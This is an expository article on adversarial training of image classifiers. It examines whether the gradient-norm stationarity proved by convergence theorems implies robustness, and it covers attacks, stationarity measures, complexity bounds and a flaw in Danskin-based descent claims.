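# Does a small gradient norm mean a robust model? Stationarity and robustness in adversarial training

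## Adversarial training and its two gradients

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, to resist inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make it fail. During training, an attack searches for the most damaging small change to each example, and the model learns from the altered example instead of the original. Theorists have proved that several versions of this procedure converge, usually in the sense that a gradient becomes small. It is not obvious how a small gradient relates to resisting attacks, partly because adversarial training involves two different gradients and people use "gradient norm" for the size of either.

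Adversarial training addresses a weakness in deep networks that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They showed that a barely visible change to an image could make a network misclassify it, and they found such changes by maximising the network's prediction error. The same change could also fool a second network that they had trained on different data, so the effect was not specific to one training run. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes a norm and a radius in the definition. The norm measures the size of a change and the radius limits it, and "this model is robust" is meaningless unless both are specified.

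The usual test case is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as ship, frog and truck. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* reserves 50,000 of them for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Researchers typically rescale these to run from 0 to 1 and limit the attacker to an ℓ∞ perturbation of ε = 8/255, meaning that no number may change by more than that amount. On the original scale, a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. The attacker can change all 3,072 values independently, so even if only whole numbers are allowed, one photograph has up to 17³⁰⁷² possible versions, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰.

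A ship altered in this way normally still looks like a ship, but not always. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimated from a small study with human subjects that roughly 10% of images no longer fit their original label after a strong attack on a robust network. A perfect score at this budget is therefore probably the wrong target, though ordinary networks score far lower anyway. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained an eight-layer network on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and it got 89.39% of the test images right. A one-step attack with ε = 8/255 cut that to 2.2%, and a ten-step attack cut it to zero.

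### Robust error and robust loss

What a defender ultimately cares about is the robust error: the share of examples for which some allowed perturbation causes a mistake. For n examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, and parameters θ (all the adjustable weights of the network), it is

robust error(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of 1[the model gets xᵢ + δᵢ wrong],

where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Robust accuracy is one minus this number. An example that the model already gets wrong counts as an error too, since δᵢ = 0 is an allowed perturbation.

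Gradient methods cannot work on this quantity directly. It is a count, so a slight change to θ usually leaves it exactly where it was, and now and then makes it jump. The standard remedy, which Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, describe before criticising it, is to put a smooth surrogate loss ℓ in place of the count. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. This yields the robust loss:

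Φ(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ).

Adversarial training tries to minimise Φ(θ), which is itself a maximum, so this is a min-max problem. The inner maximisation, for fixed θ, is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is the defender's. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this formulation central to the subject.

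In one simple case the inner problem has an exact answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, looked at logistic regression, where the model computes a score w·x + b and predicts the label +1 or −1 from its sign. The ordinary loss is ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))). An attacker with budget ε can push the score the wrong way by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, so the worst-case loss is

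ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

The attacker does this by moving every input value by exactly ε, in the direction given by the sign of its weight. This attack raised the error of such a model from 1.6% to 99% in telling handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a much larger budget of 0.25. Deep networks have no such formula, so the attacker has to search.

### One round of training

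The search follows the input gradient, g = ∇ₓℓ(θ, x, y), which has one component for each of the 3,072 numbers in the image. Close to x, a perturbation δ changes the loss by about g·δ. If no component of δ may exceed ε in size, the best choice is to match the sign of every component of g. That is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓℓ(θ, x, y)).

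The predicted rise in the loss is ε‖g‖₁. If the components of g have an average size of m, the rise is (8/255) × 3,072 × m, or about 96m, so changes too small to see in any one pixel can add up to a large rise in the loss. Random noise of the same size raises the loss far less, because its effects mostly cancel.

FGSM trusts the straight-line approximation all the way to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

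xᵏ = Π(xᵏ⁻¹ + α · sign(∇ₓℓ(θ, xᵏ⁻¹, y))).

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed value. Despite its name, PGD performs gradient ascent on the loss, which is the same as descent on the negative loss. For example, with steps of 2/255, a pixel value of 100 reaches 108 after four upward steps. A fifth would give 110, and the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient changes sign along the way, the next step moves the value in the opposite direction, which a single FGSM step cannot do. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget.

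One round of adversarial training then goes as follows. The algorithm draws a batch B of training examples and, with θ held fixed, attacks each of them separately, which yields perturbations δ̂ᵢ. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ at the attacked inputs, treating the perturbations as constants, and takes a step of size η downhill:

θ ← θ − η · (1/|B|) Σᵢ∈B ∇_θ ℓ(θ, xᵢ + δ̂ᵢ, yᵢ).

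Adversarial training then discards the perturbations, because they were computed for the old parameters. The next time the same image comes up, the attack starts afresh. Each round therefore uses the input gradient several times to change the image and the parameter gradient once to update the weights. Bartoldson and colleagues, whose own recipe uses ten steps of size 2/255, estimate that a round with ten attack steps takes about nine times as much compute as a round of ordinary training.

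The procedure makes models much more robust. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 against a seven-step PGD attack. It reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. With ordinary training, the same architecture had reached 95.2% on clean images. Results have improved a good deal since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 defended CIFAR-10 models at this budget. The most robust scores 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The best ordinary classifier scores 99.5% on clean images.

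### Two things called "gradient norm"

Convergence theorems concern the parameter gradient of the robust loss, ∇Φ(θ). Its norm determines how much a small training step can still reduce the loss. For a small step size η, one exact gradient step lowers Φ by about η‖∇Φ(θ)‖², which is 0.00001 when the norm is 0.01 and η is 0.1. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) gives the usual definition for min-max problems, in which θ is a τ-stationary point if ‖∇Φ(θ)‖ ≤ τ. Many papers, including that one, write the tolerance τ as ε, but it is unrelated to the attacker's budget.

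The size of the input gradient, by contrast, measures how fast the loss changes as the image changes and the model stays fixed. This sounds much closer to robustness, so it is easy to confuse the two gradients. The theorems do not guarantee that small changes in the image barely affect the loss, though a reader may assume this on seeing that "the gradient norm is small."

A model with a single weight can have a zero input gradient without being at a stationary point of the robust loss. Suppose the score is wx, with logistic loss and a perturbation budget of ε = 0.1. The training inputs are x = 1 and x = −1, in equal numbers, and at each input three quarters of the labels match the sign of x and the rest are wrong. When w = 0, the score is zero for every x, so the input gradient is zero everywhere. The model is useless, but training can still improve it, since raising w from zero lowers the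 robust loss at an initial rate of 0.2 per unit of w.

At w ≈ 0.94 the parameter gradient is zero but the input gradient is not. Three correctly labelled examples pull w up exactly as hard as one mislabelled example pulls it down, and Φ is at its minimum. Per unit of x, the loss changes by about 0.26 at the correctly labelled examples and by 0.68 at the mislabelled ones. Yet no allowed perturbation flips a prediction, because moving x from 1 to 0.9 leaves the score positive. In this model, then, the classifier is as robust as the data permit even though its input gradient is well above that of the worthless classifier, whose input gradient is zero.

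There is a real mathematical link between the two gradients, which may feed the confusion. The first layer of most networks multiplies the input by a weight matrix W₁. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, used this to show that for a single example and a model output f,

‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖∇_W₁ f‖.

By the chain rule, the same inequality holds with the loss in place of f. They also measured both gradients of f in networks trained in the ordinary way and found a strong correlation. So a small parameter gradient limits the input gradient if it is small for each example separately. But a convergence theorem bounds only the norm of the average gradient over examples, which can be zero even when the individual gradients are not, as in the one-weight model at w ≈ 0.94.

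The factor ‖W₁‖/‖x‖ is also a problem. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) points out that, because of this factor, the inequality alone cannot explain the correlation that Ma and Ying observed. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, shows why. Multiplying all its first-layer weights by 10 and dividing its second-layer weights by 10 changes no prediction or input gradient, but it shrinks the first-layer part of the parameter gradient tenfold and increases the second-layer part tenfold. Two networks that behave identically under every attack can therefore have different parameter-gradient norms, so that norm alone cannot measure robustness. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, reworks Ma and Ying's theory to remove this kind of arbitrariness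 from their measure of flatness.

A small input gradient is not good evidence of robustness either. A model can have tiny input gradients at the points where an attack starts and still have adversarial examples nearby, which researchers call gradient masking.

### From a small gradient norm to a robust model

Wang and colleagues explicitly infer robustness from stationarity. They use a criterion based on the input gradient to measure how well each attack has converged, and they prove a bound on the average squared norm of the parameter gradient over training. They then conclude that in practice, if the attacks are accurate enough, their algorithm "can find a robust model".

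The theorem may be correct, and the conclusion may even be true of the trained networks, since the experiments did show improved robustness. But the theorem may not support the conclusion. To infer that a model is robust from a small gradient norm, one has to establish five things.

1. The right gradient: the algorithm computes gradients at whatever inputs its attack found, and these need not give the gradient of Φ if the attack missed the worst case.
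2. A low loss: a zero gradient shows that Φ is flat to first order at θ, which can happen at any height, and Mądry and colleagues themselves warn that the final value of the loss must also be small.
3. Few errors: Φ averages a smooth stand-in for mistakes, so a given value of Φ can go with quite different numbers of fooled examples.
4. New data: the Φ that training minimises is an average over the training images, whereas an attacker in the real world will alter images that the model has never seen.
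5. Stronger attacks: a measured robust accuracy counts only the failures that one particular attack managed to find, and a better attack may find more.

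## What a convergence theorem proves

Nobody knows how to find the lowest point of a general nonconvex function efficiently, and the robust loss Φ of a neural network is nonconvex. Theorists therefore settle for a point where Φ is nearly flat. For a smooth loss, the gradient norm is the obvious measure of flatness. But Φ is a maximum over perturbations, and a maximum of smooth functions can have kinks, where it has no gradient. To deal with this, papers on min-max problems use three measures of stationarity, and a point can be nearly stationary by one measure but far from stationary by another.

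### Three measures of a small gradient

Here f(θ, δ) is the loss at parameters θ under perturbation δ, and Φ(θ) is the maximum of f(θ, δ) over the allowed δ. *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2025) defines all three measures and shows how to convert between them.

The simplest measure of stationarity is the norm of ∇Φ(θ), which is defined only where Φ has a gradient. Theorists usually ensure that it has one by assuming that f is strongly concave in δ, meaning that the loss curves downwards everywhere in δ by at least some amount μ > 0. The worst perturbation is then unique, and ∇Φ(θ) equals the parameter gradient of f at that perturbation. The worst perturbation also moves gradually as training changes θ. If the gradients of f change at a rate of at most β, then moving θ by a distance r moves the worst perturbation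 by at most κr, where κ = β/μ is the condition number. When the loss curves only slightly in δ, μ is small and κ is large, so a small training step can move the worst perturbation a long way.

Without strong concavity, several perturbations can maximize the loss equally, and Φ can have a kink at weights where this happens. The one-weight model of the previous section has a kink at w = 0, because the attacker's best direction flips with the sign of w. Suppose half of its labels are wrong instead of a quarter. Then w = 0 is the best weight, but Φ has a slope of −0.05 just to the left and +0.05 just to the right. Training can get arbitrarily close to the minimum without the gradient norm ever falling below 0.05.

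The Moreau envelope gets round this by smoothing Φ. For a smoothing parameter λ > 0, it is

Φ_λ(θ) = min over w of [Φ(w) + ‖w − θ‖² / (2λ)].

The envelope at θ is the minimum, over all points w, of the loss at w plus a penalty that grows with the distance between w and θ. For example, Φ(θ) = |θ| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, where it has a kink. With λ = 0.5, its envelope is θ² for |θ| ≤ 0.5 and |θ| − 0.25 beyond that, which is smooth at zero. At θ = 0.01, the slope of |θ| is still 1, but the slope of the envelope is 0.02, which correctly indicates that the minimum is close.

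A small envelope gradient means that Φ has a small subgradient at a point near θ. (At a kink in one dimension, the subgradients are all the slopes from the left-hand one to the right-hand one.) If ŵ achieves the minimum in the formula, the envelope's gradient is (θ − ŵ)/λ, which is also a subgradient of Φ at ŵ. So if the envelope's gradient has norm at most τ, ŵ is within λτ of θ, and Φ has a subgradient of norm at most τ at ŵ. The guarantee applies to ŵ rather than to the trained model θ, and if Φ has a kink at ŵ, the small subgradient may be a weighted average of large gradients that cancel, one for each of the tied perturbations. The construction works if Φ is weakly convex, meaning that adding a large enough multiple of ‖θ‖² makes it convex. Φ is weakly convex if f is smooth.

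The remaining measure, joint stationarity, applies to a pair (θ, δ) and does not involve Φ. It requires that neither player can improve to first order. The parameter gradient of f at (θ, δ) must have norm at most τ, and one small step of gradient ascent in δ, projected back into the budget, must barely change δ. The definition does not require δ to be the worst perturbation.

A jointly stationary pair can be far from minimizing the robust loss. Ostrovskii, Barazandeh and Razaviyayn (2021) give an example in *Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization with a Small Maximization Domain*. Let f(θ, δ) = θδ − δ³/3, with δ between −2 and 2. At θ = 0 and δ = 0, both partial derivatives are zero, so the pair is jointly stationary for every τ. It is the only pair at which neither player has a first-order gain. But with θ = 0, the attacker could raise the loss from 0 to 8/3 by choosing δ = −2. The robust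 loss at θ = 0 is therefore 8/3, with a slope of −2. It falls as θ increases to 1, where it reaches its minimum of 2/3, a quarter of its value at θ = 0.

This cannot happen if f is concave in δ, because a perturbation that the attacker cannot improve to first order is then the worst one. The two measures are then interchangeable, but the joint measure needs a tighter tolerance to give the same guarantee about Φ. Lin and colleagues calculate how much tighter. With strong concavity, a joint tolerance of τ/(2κ) ensures that ‖∇Φ(θ)‖ ≤ 2τ. If κ = 100, guaranteeing a gradient norm of at most 0.02 for Φ by this bound takes a joint tolerance of 0.00005. With plain concavity, the joint tolerance has to shrink in proportion to τ². "Convergence to a τ-stationary point" is therefore a considerably weaker result in the joint sense than it is for Φ.

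### What stationarity costs

Lin and colleagues analyse a simple algorithm, two-timescale gradient descent ascent. Each iteration takes one downhill step in θ and one uphill step in δ. The steps in θ are much smaller, so that the perturbation can adjust as the model changes. Standard adversarial training instead discards its perturbations after each iteration and computes new ones from scratch.

In the strongly concave case, the algorithm needs on the order of κ²/τ² gradient evaluations to find a τ-stationary point of Φ. In the concave case, with stationarity measured by the Moreau envelope, it needs on the order of 1/τ⁶. Tightening τ from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 100 times as much computation in the first case and a million times as much in the second. With noisy gradients, such as those from small batches, the algorithm needs on the order of κ³/τ⁴ and 1/τ⁸ evaluations, respectively.

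Some of this is due to the algorithm and some is unavoidable. When that paper appeared in January 2025, nobody had proved a lower bound specific to the concave case that matched the best algorithms. Several papers from September 2026 now give one. *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Wu, Gu and Yang, 2026) proves that a broad class of methods needs at least order 1/τ³ evaluations with exact gradients and 1/τ⁶ with noisy ones. *Optimal Deterministic First-Order Oracle Complexity for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Pan, Zheng and Li, 2026) extends the 1/τ³ bound to every deterministic method that uses only function values and gradients, and gives an algorithm that attains it. For the strongly concave case with noisy gradients, *Tight Lower Bounds for Stochastic Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wu and Yang, 2026) raises the lower bound from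 order κ^(1/3)/τ⁴ to κ/τ⁴, which existing algorithms match.

| Loss as a function of δ | Measure | Gradients | Two-timescale algorithm | Best possible order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly concave | Norm of ∇Φ | Exact | κ²/τ² | √κ/τ² |
| Strongly concave | Norm of ∇Φ | Noisy | κ³/τ⁴ | κ/τ⁴ |
| Concave | Moreau envelope | Exact | 1/τ⁶ | 1/τ³ |
| Concave | Moreau envelope | Noisy | 1/τ⁸ | 1/τ⁶ |
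| Concave | Joint | Exact | – | 1/τ^2.5 |

(The table leaves out logarithmic factors and constants such as the initial loss.)

The lower bounds come from specially built functions whose variables form a chain. Each gradient reveals at most one new variable in the chain, and the gradient of Φ stays large until the algorithm reaches the last one. With noise, a gradient reveals the next variable only occasionally, which multiplies the number of gradients needed. The loss of a network trained on photographs need not have this structure, so the bounds limit what a general theorem can guarantee but do not predict how long a real training run takes.

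Joint stationarity is a weaker property than Moreau stationarity and takes less computation to reach, by a factor of about ten at τ = 0.01. Pan and colleagues show that no deterministic algorithm can close this gap. Assuming strong concavity helps far more, bringing the dependence on τ down to 1/τ², the same as for minimising an ordinary smooth loss with no attacker. However, Wu and colleagues point out that many adversarial problems do not have this curvature.

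### A theorem about adversarial training

Wang and colleagues also rely on strong concavity. The previous section quoted their step from convergence to "a robust model". Their theorem is worth examining closely because it concerns neural networks and attacks with a fixed budget.

They first need a number for how well an attack has done. Let x be the original image, X the box of allowed images around it, x̂ the attacked image and g the input gradient at x̂. Their first-order stationary condition, or FOSC, is

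c(x̂) = max over x′ in X of (x′ − x̂)·g.

This is the further rise in the loss that the attacker could still expect if the loss continued in a straight line from x̂. The best x′ is the corner of the box that lies in the direction of the gradient's signs, x + ε·sign(g). Substituting it gives a closed form:

c(x̂) = ε‖g‖₁ − (x̂ − x)·g.

Suppose an image has two pixels, the budget is 0.1 and the gradient is g = (2, −1). An attack that has raised the first pixel by 0.1 and left the second unchanged has c = 0.1 × 3 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.1. If the gradient stayed the same, lowering the second pixel by 0.1 would raise the loss by 0.1 and reduce c to zero.

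FOSC is never negative, and a smaller value means the attack can gain less, to first order, by changing the perturbation further. In the paper that introduced FOSC, lower values accompanied stronger attacks. But FOSC measures only the attacker's half of joint stationarity, and it can also miss a more damaging perturbation elsewhere. In the example of Ostrovskii and colleagues, the perturbation δ = 0 has a zero gradient at θ = 0, so its FOSC is zero, even though δ = −2 does far more damage.

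The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The gradients change at limited rates. The parameter gradient changes by at most L_θθ per unit of movement in θ and by at most L_θx per unit of movement in the image. The input gradient changes by at most L_xθ per unit of movement in θ.
- Within the box around each training image, the loss is μ-strongly concave in the image.
- The noise from using batches gives the parameter gradient a variance of at most σ².

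Let Δ be the gap between the initial value of Φ and its minimum, and let L = L_θx L_xθ/μ + L_θθ, which bounds how fast ∇Φ can change. Suppose that every attack during training reaches a FOSC of at most δ (a tolerance here, not a perturbation). Then, for a suitable step size and a large enough number of steps T, the average of the expected squared gradient norm over training satisfies

(1/T) Σₜ E‖∇Φ(θᵗ)‖² ≤ 4σ√(LΔ/T) + 2L_θx²δ/μ.

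The first term comes from the usual argument about gradient descent. Each step lowers Φ by an amount proportional to the squared gradient norm, apart from errors due to noise and curvature. Since Φ cannot fall by more than Δ in total, the gradient cannot stay large for long. More noise or a larger initial gap raises this term, and training for four times as many steps halves it.

The second term comes from imperfect attacks. Under strong concavity, an attacked image with a FOSC of at most δ lies within √(δ/μ) of the worst one. The parameter gradient at the attacked image is therefore off by at most L_θx√(δ/μ). Squaring this bound and doubling the result gives the second term, which does not depend on T. Longer training does not remove this error, because every step follows a slightly wrong gradient.

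This second term can dominate the bound. For illustration, let σ = 1, L = 120, Δ = 2, T = 10⁶, L_θx = 10, δ = 0.01 and μ = 1. The first term is 4 × √(240/10⁶), or about 0.06, and the second is 2 × 100 × 0.01 = 2. The theorem guarantees an average squared norm of at most about 2.06, which corresponds to a gradient norm of about 1.4. A hundred times as many steps would cut the first term to 0.006 and the total to 2.006. If the two terms contribute equally, lowering the bound to 0.01 (a gradient norm of 0.1) would take about 150 million steps and a FOSC of at most 0.000025 in every attack.

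Actual training does not enforce this. The algorithm of Wang and colleagues deliberately starts with weak attacks. It stops attacking an image when FOSC falls below a threshold, which starts at 0.5 and declines to zero over the first 100 of 120 passes through CIFAR-10. It also stops after ten attack steps even if FOSC is still above the threshold, so a threshold of zero does not ensure a FOSC of zero.

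The bound is also sensitive to μ. If μ were 0.01 instead of 1, the second term would rise from 2 to 200. With L_xθ = 10 and L_θθ = 20, L would rise from the 120 used above to 10,020, and the first term would rise to about 0.57. The bound grows without limit as μ approaches 0 and the dome flattens, so it eventually guarantees nothing.

### Is the loss strongly concave in the image?

For the most common kind of classifier, the answer is no, and it takes only a few lines to prove it. ReLU units, convolutions and max-pooling are all piecewise linear, as is batch normalisation once its statistics are fixed. A network built from them divides the space of images into regions, and within each region its class scores are a linear function of the image, z = Ax + b. The cross-entropy loss for the correct label y is

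ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − z_y.

Now move the image in some direction v without leaving the region. Each score zⱼ changes at a constant rate aⱼ = (Av)ⱼ. If pⱼ is the probability that the model gives to class j, the second derivative of the loss along v is

Σⱼ pⱼaⱼ² − (Σⱼ pⱼaⱼ)².

This is the variance of the rates aⱼ under the model's own probabilities, so it cannot be negative, and the loss is convex in the image within each region. Strong concavity requires the second derivative to be at most −μ in every unit direction v. The box around an image contains an open piece of at least one region, however small the budget, so the assumption fails for every image and every setting of the weights.

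Even plain concavity would require the variance to be zero for every direction in every region that the box touches, so the loss would be constant over the whole box. The convergence rates for concave problems therefore apply to such a network only if the attacker cannot change the loss.

The one-weight model has a single region, and the loss curves upwards there too. For a correctly labelled example at x = 1 with w = 0.94, the second derivative of the loss in x is about +0.18. In a deep network, the loss can bend downwards only along the kinks where regions meet. These downward bends allow several separate local maxima within one box.

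Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ReLU and max-pooling violate the exact conditions of the classical theorem on differentiating a maximum. They defend their smoothness assumption by citing results that very wide networks are approximately smooth. They defend their strong concavity assumption by citing a connection with distributionally robust optimisation. In one version of that problem, a quadratic penalty on the distance the attacker moves the image replaces the fixed limit ε. If the loss is smooth in the image, a large enough penalty outweighs any upward curvature and makes the penalised loss strongly concave. But the penalised objective differs from the robust loss with a fixed ε, and a ReLU network can also have sharp upward kinks, which no finite penalty removes.

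They also suggest that the attacker's problem becomes "more concave" as ε shrinks. It does become easier but, judging by the derivation above, for a different reason. A smaller box overlaps fewer regions, and the loss is nearly linear over a short enough distance, so a single gradient step finds nearly the worst corner.

Adversarial training may still converge, because strong concavity is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. In logistic regression, for example, the loss is convex in the input, yet the worst perturbation is easy to find and, if no weight is zero, unique. The proof that the assumption fails does not cover networks with smooth activation functions, but someone would still have to show that their loss is strongly concave. Because the assumption fails for the ReLU networks people usually train, the theorem does not apply to them, and their robustness needs some other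 explanation.

### What the bound leaves out

Even if all the assumptions held and the right-hand side were tiny, the bound would apply to an average over training, while users deploy one particular model, normally one from near the end. If the squared gradient norm averages 0.01 over a million steps, at least half of the steps have a value of 0.02 or less. The final step could still have a value of 10,000 if the value at every other step were zero. Lin and colleagues likewise guarantee only that their algorithm visits a stationary point at some iteration, and the algorithm returns an iterate drawn at random. They note that practitioners instead tend to stop when the learning curve levels off.

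The theorem also gives no upper bound on Φ at the point the algorithm finds. Adding 10 to the loss of every example leaves the gradients unchanged, along with L, σ, μ, the FOSC values and Δ, which is a difference between two values of Φ. The proof still holds, but the robust loss is now at least 10 everywhere.

The bound also does not involve classification errors or new images. If the CIFAR-10 labels were shuffled at random, the theorem would still apply, though its constants might change. A model trained on those labels could satisfy the bound without learning anything that helps it classify new images.

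### When the loss is not concave

Strong concavity fails, and there is probably no useful convergence theorem that does without it in full generality. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) studies smooth functions that are neither convex for the defender nor concave for the attacker. A point at which both players have made their best choice may not exist. With f(x, y) = (x − y)² on the interval from 0 to 1, for example, the minimising player does best by matching the other's choice, and the maximising player does best by moving as far from it as possible. The paper proves that deciding whether even an approximate solution of this kind exists is NP-hard.

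Approximate local solutions, where neither player gains much from a small move, always exist if the neighbourhood is small enough. In the (x − y)² example they include every pair with x = y, where the gradient is zero even though the maximising player has made the worst possible choice. Finding such a solution is PPAD-complete in general. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but no known efficient algorithm, and its best-known member is computing a Nash equilibrium. Daskalakis and his co-authors also proved, without relying on any conjecture about complexity classes, that an algorithm that learns about f only through its values and gradients needs a number of queries exponential in the dimension, the inverse tolerance or one of the smoothness constants.

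Plain minimisation is much easier because every sufficiently small gradient step lowers the loss, which is bounded below. When one player descends and the other ascends, no single quantity has to improve, and the two can cycle without converging.

For several years it was unclear whether this hardness applied to adversarial training. The proof by Daskalakis and colleagues used joint constraints, where one player's allowed moves depend on the other's choice. The constraints in adversarial training are separate, since the attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255 whatever the weights are. The difference matters because when the function is concave for the attacker, the problem is tractable under separate constraints, but the same lower bound holds under joint constraints.

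Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that the problem remains PPAD-hard when each player has a separate box. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, then proved the exponential lower bound on queries for the same setting. The bound holds even if the required tolerance shrinks only polynomially with the dimension.

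These worst-case results about joint stationarity rule out an efficient algorithm with a guarantee for all smooth losses, but they do not imply that any particular image classifier is hard to train. Any theorem that guarantees an efficient algorithm must therefore rely on some special feature of the problem, and the attacker's small budget is an obvious candidate.

Ostrovskii and colleagues show that if the diameter of the attacker's set is small enough relative to τ, one can replace f by a simple approximation in δ and still find a point that is stationary for the true Φ, up to a constant factor. For a diameter of order τ, this takes on the order of 1/τ² gradient evaluations and doesn't require concavity. At that size, even an approximation that ignores δ is enough, so ordinary training on clean images already reaches a nearly stationary point of the robust loss. This is because the attack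 can change the parameter gradient only by an amount within the tolerance. Stationarity at such a tolerance therefore cannot be evidence that a model has learned to resist attacks.

The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is well outside this range. It is a small change to one pixel value, but the theorem's condition is on the Euclidean diameter of the attacker's set, which is 2 × (8/255) × √3072, or about 3.5. With L_θx = 10 and τ = 0.1, as above, the diameter would have to be of order 0.01 for the attack to be ignored.

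Convergence to a stationary point of Φ would be much less of a problem if the defender had a perfect attack. Ostrovskii and colleagues recount earlier work showing that, without assuming any concavity, order 1/τ⁴ calls to an oracle that returns the exact worst case, and as many parameter gradients, are enough to make the gradient of the Moreau envelope small. In practice the defender has PGD, which follows the input gradient uphill and can't guarantee that there is no worse perturbation elsewhere in the box.

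## When the worst case is not found or not unique

Adversarial training computes the parameter gradient at the perturbation the attack returns and treats it as the gradient of the robust loss Φ. The two gradients are equal if the attack has found the worst perturbation and no other perturbation is equally bad. Otherwise, the gradient norm measured during training can be zero where Φ is steep, or large at the minimum of Φ.

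### Danskin's theorem and a false corollary

The link between the two gradients is Danskin's theorem, from 1967. It assumes that the parameter gradient of the loss f(θ, δ) exists and varies continuously with θ and δ. For given parameters, several perturbations may tie for the highest loss. As *Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence Functions* (2020) states the theorem, the slope of Φ when θ moves in a direction r is

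Φ′(θ; r) = max over the tied δ of r · ∇_θ f(θ, δ).

If there is only one worst perturbation, ∇Φ(θ) is the parameter gradient of the loss at that perturbation. If several tie, the slope of Φ in direction r is the slope of whichever tied loss rises fastest in that direction. A step must therefore lower the loss at every tied perturbation to lower Φ.

In a corollary in their appendix, Mądry and colleagues made the stronger claim that if g is the gradient at any one of the worst perturbations and is not zero, moving θ along −g lowers Φ. Their proof puts r = g into the formula, which gives a slope of at least g·g. This is positive, so Φ rises along g. But it doesn't follow that Φ falls along −g, because at a kink Φ can rise in both directions, as |θ| does at zero.

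Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample in which a step along −g raises the robust loss at any learning rate. A simple case shows how this can happen. Let

Φ(θ) = max(θ₁ + θ₂, −2θ₁ + θ₂).

This is the robust loss when f(θ, δ) = θ₂ + θ₁(3δ − 1)/2 and δ runs from −1 to 1. At the origin both terms are zero, and their gradients are (1, 1) and (−2, 1). A step of size η against the first gradient leads to (−η, −η), where the first term is −2η but the second is +η, so Φ rises from 0 to η. A step against the second gradient leads to (2η, −η) and also raises Φ to η. A step against (0, 1) instead lowers both terms, and therefore Φ, to −η.

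The loss is linear in δ, so even FGSM always finds a worst perturbation, and a better attack would not help here. The problem is that a step chosen to reduce the loss at one perturbation can increase it at another, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains when summarising Latorre and colleagues' argument.

The good direction in the example comes from averaging the two gradients. Two thirds of the first plus one third of the second is (0, 1). In general, the steepest descent direction is opposite to the shortest weighted average of the tied gradients. If that average is zero, Φ has no downhill direction to first order, and θ is stationary. Danskin's Descent Direction, the method of Latorre and colleagues, approximates the steepest direction using a finite number of adversarial examples, since nobody can list all the tied perturbations.

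Latorre and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10, this method made robustness rise faster early in training than PGD did, and made training more stable, for networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation. PGD still gave better results for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, which are the usual choice. They acknowledge that current theory cannot explain why.

Ordinary training may work partly because alternating steps average the gradients. If the example starts at the origin with η = 0.1 and each step goes against the gradient of the larger term, with the initial tie broken in favour of (1, 1), Φ goes from 0 to 0.1, then to −0.1, then to −0.3. The first step increases Φ, but the three steps together move θ by 0.3 along −(0, 1). A method that relies on the corollary can therefore still make progress even though the corollary is false. This doesn't explain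 why PGD should beat the corrected direction.

Exact ties are also rare, because a function like Φ has a gradient at almost every θ. But near a tie, only short steps are sure to lower Φ. At θ = (0.01, 0) the worst perturbation is unique, and a step against its gradient lowers Φ if η is below 0.03. With η = 0.1, the step raises Φ from 0.01 to 0.08.

Near-ties may be common in real networks. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual CIFAR-10 and MNIST images. For each image, the final losses were very similar, but the perturbations that produced them were about as far apart as random points in the box. The researchers took the similar losses as evidence that PGD solves the inner maximisation well. The same finding suggests that many different perturbations are almost equally bad. Following the gradient at just one of them is risky only if the parameter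 gradients at those perturbations conflict, and the distance between perturbations does not show whether they do.

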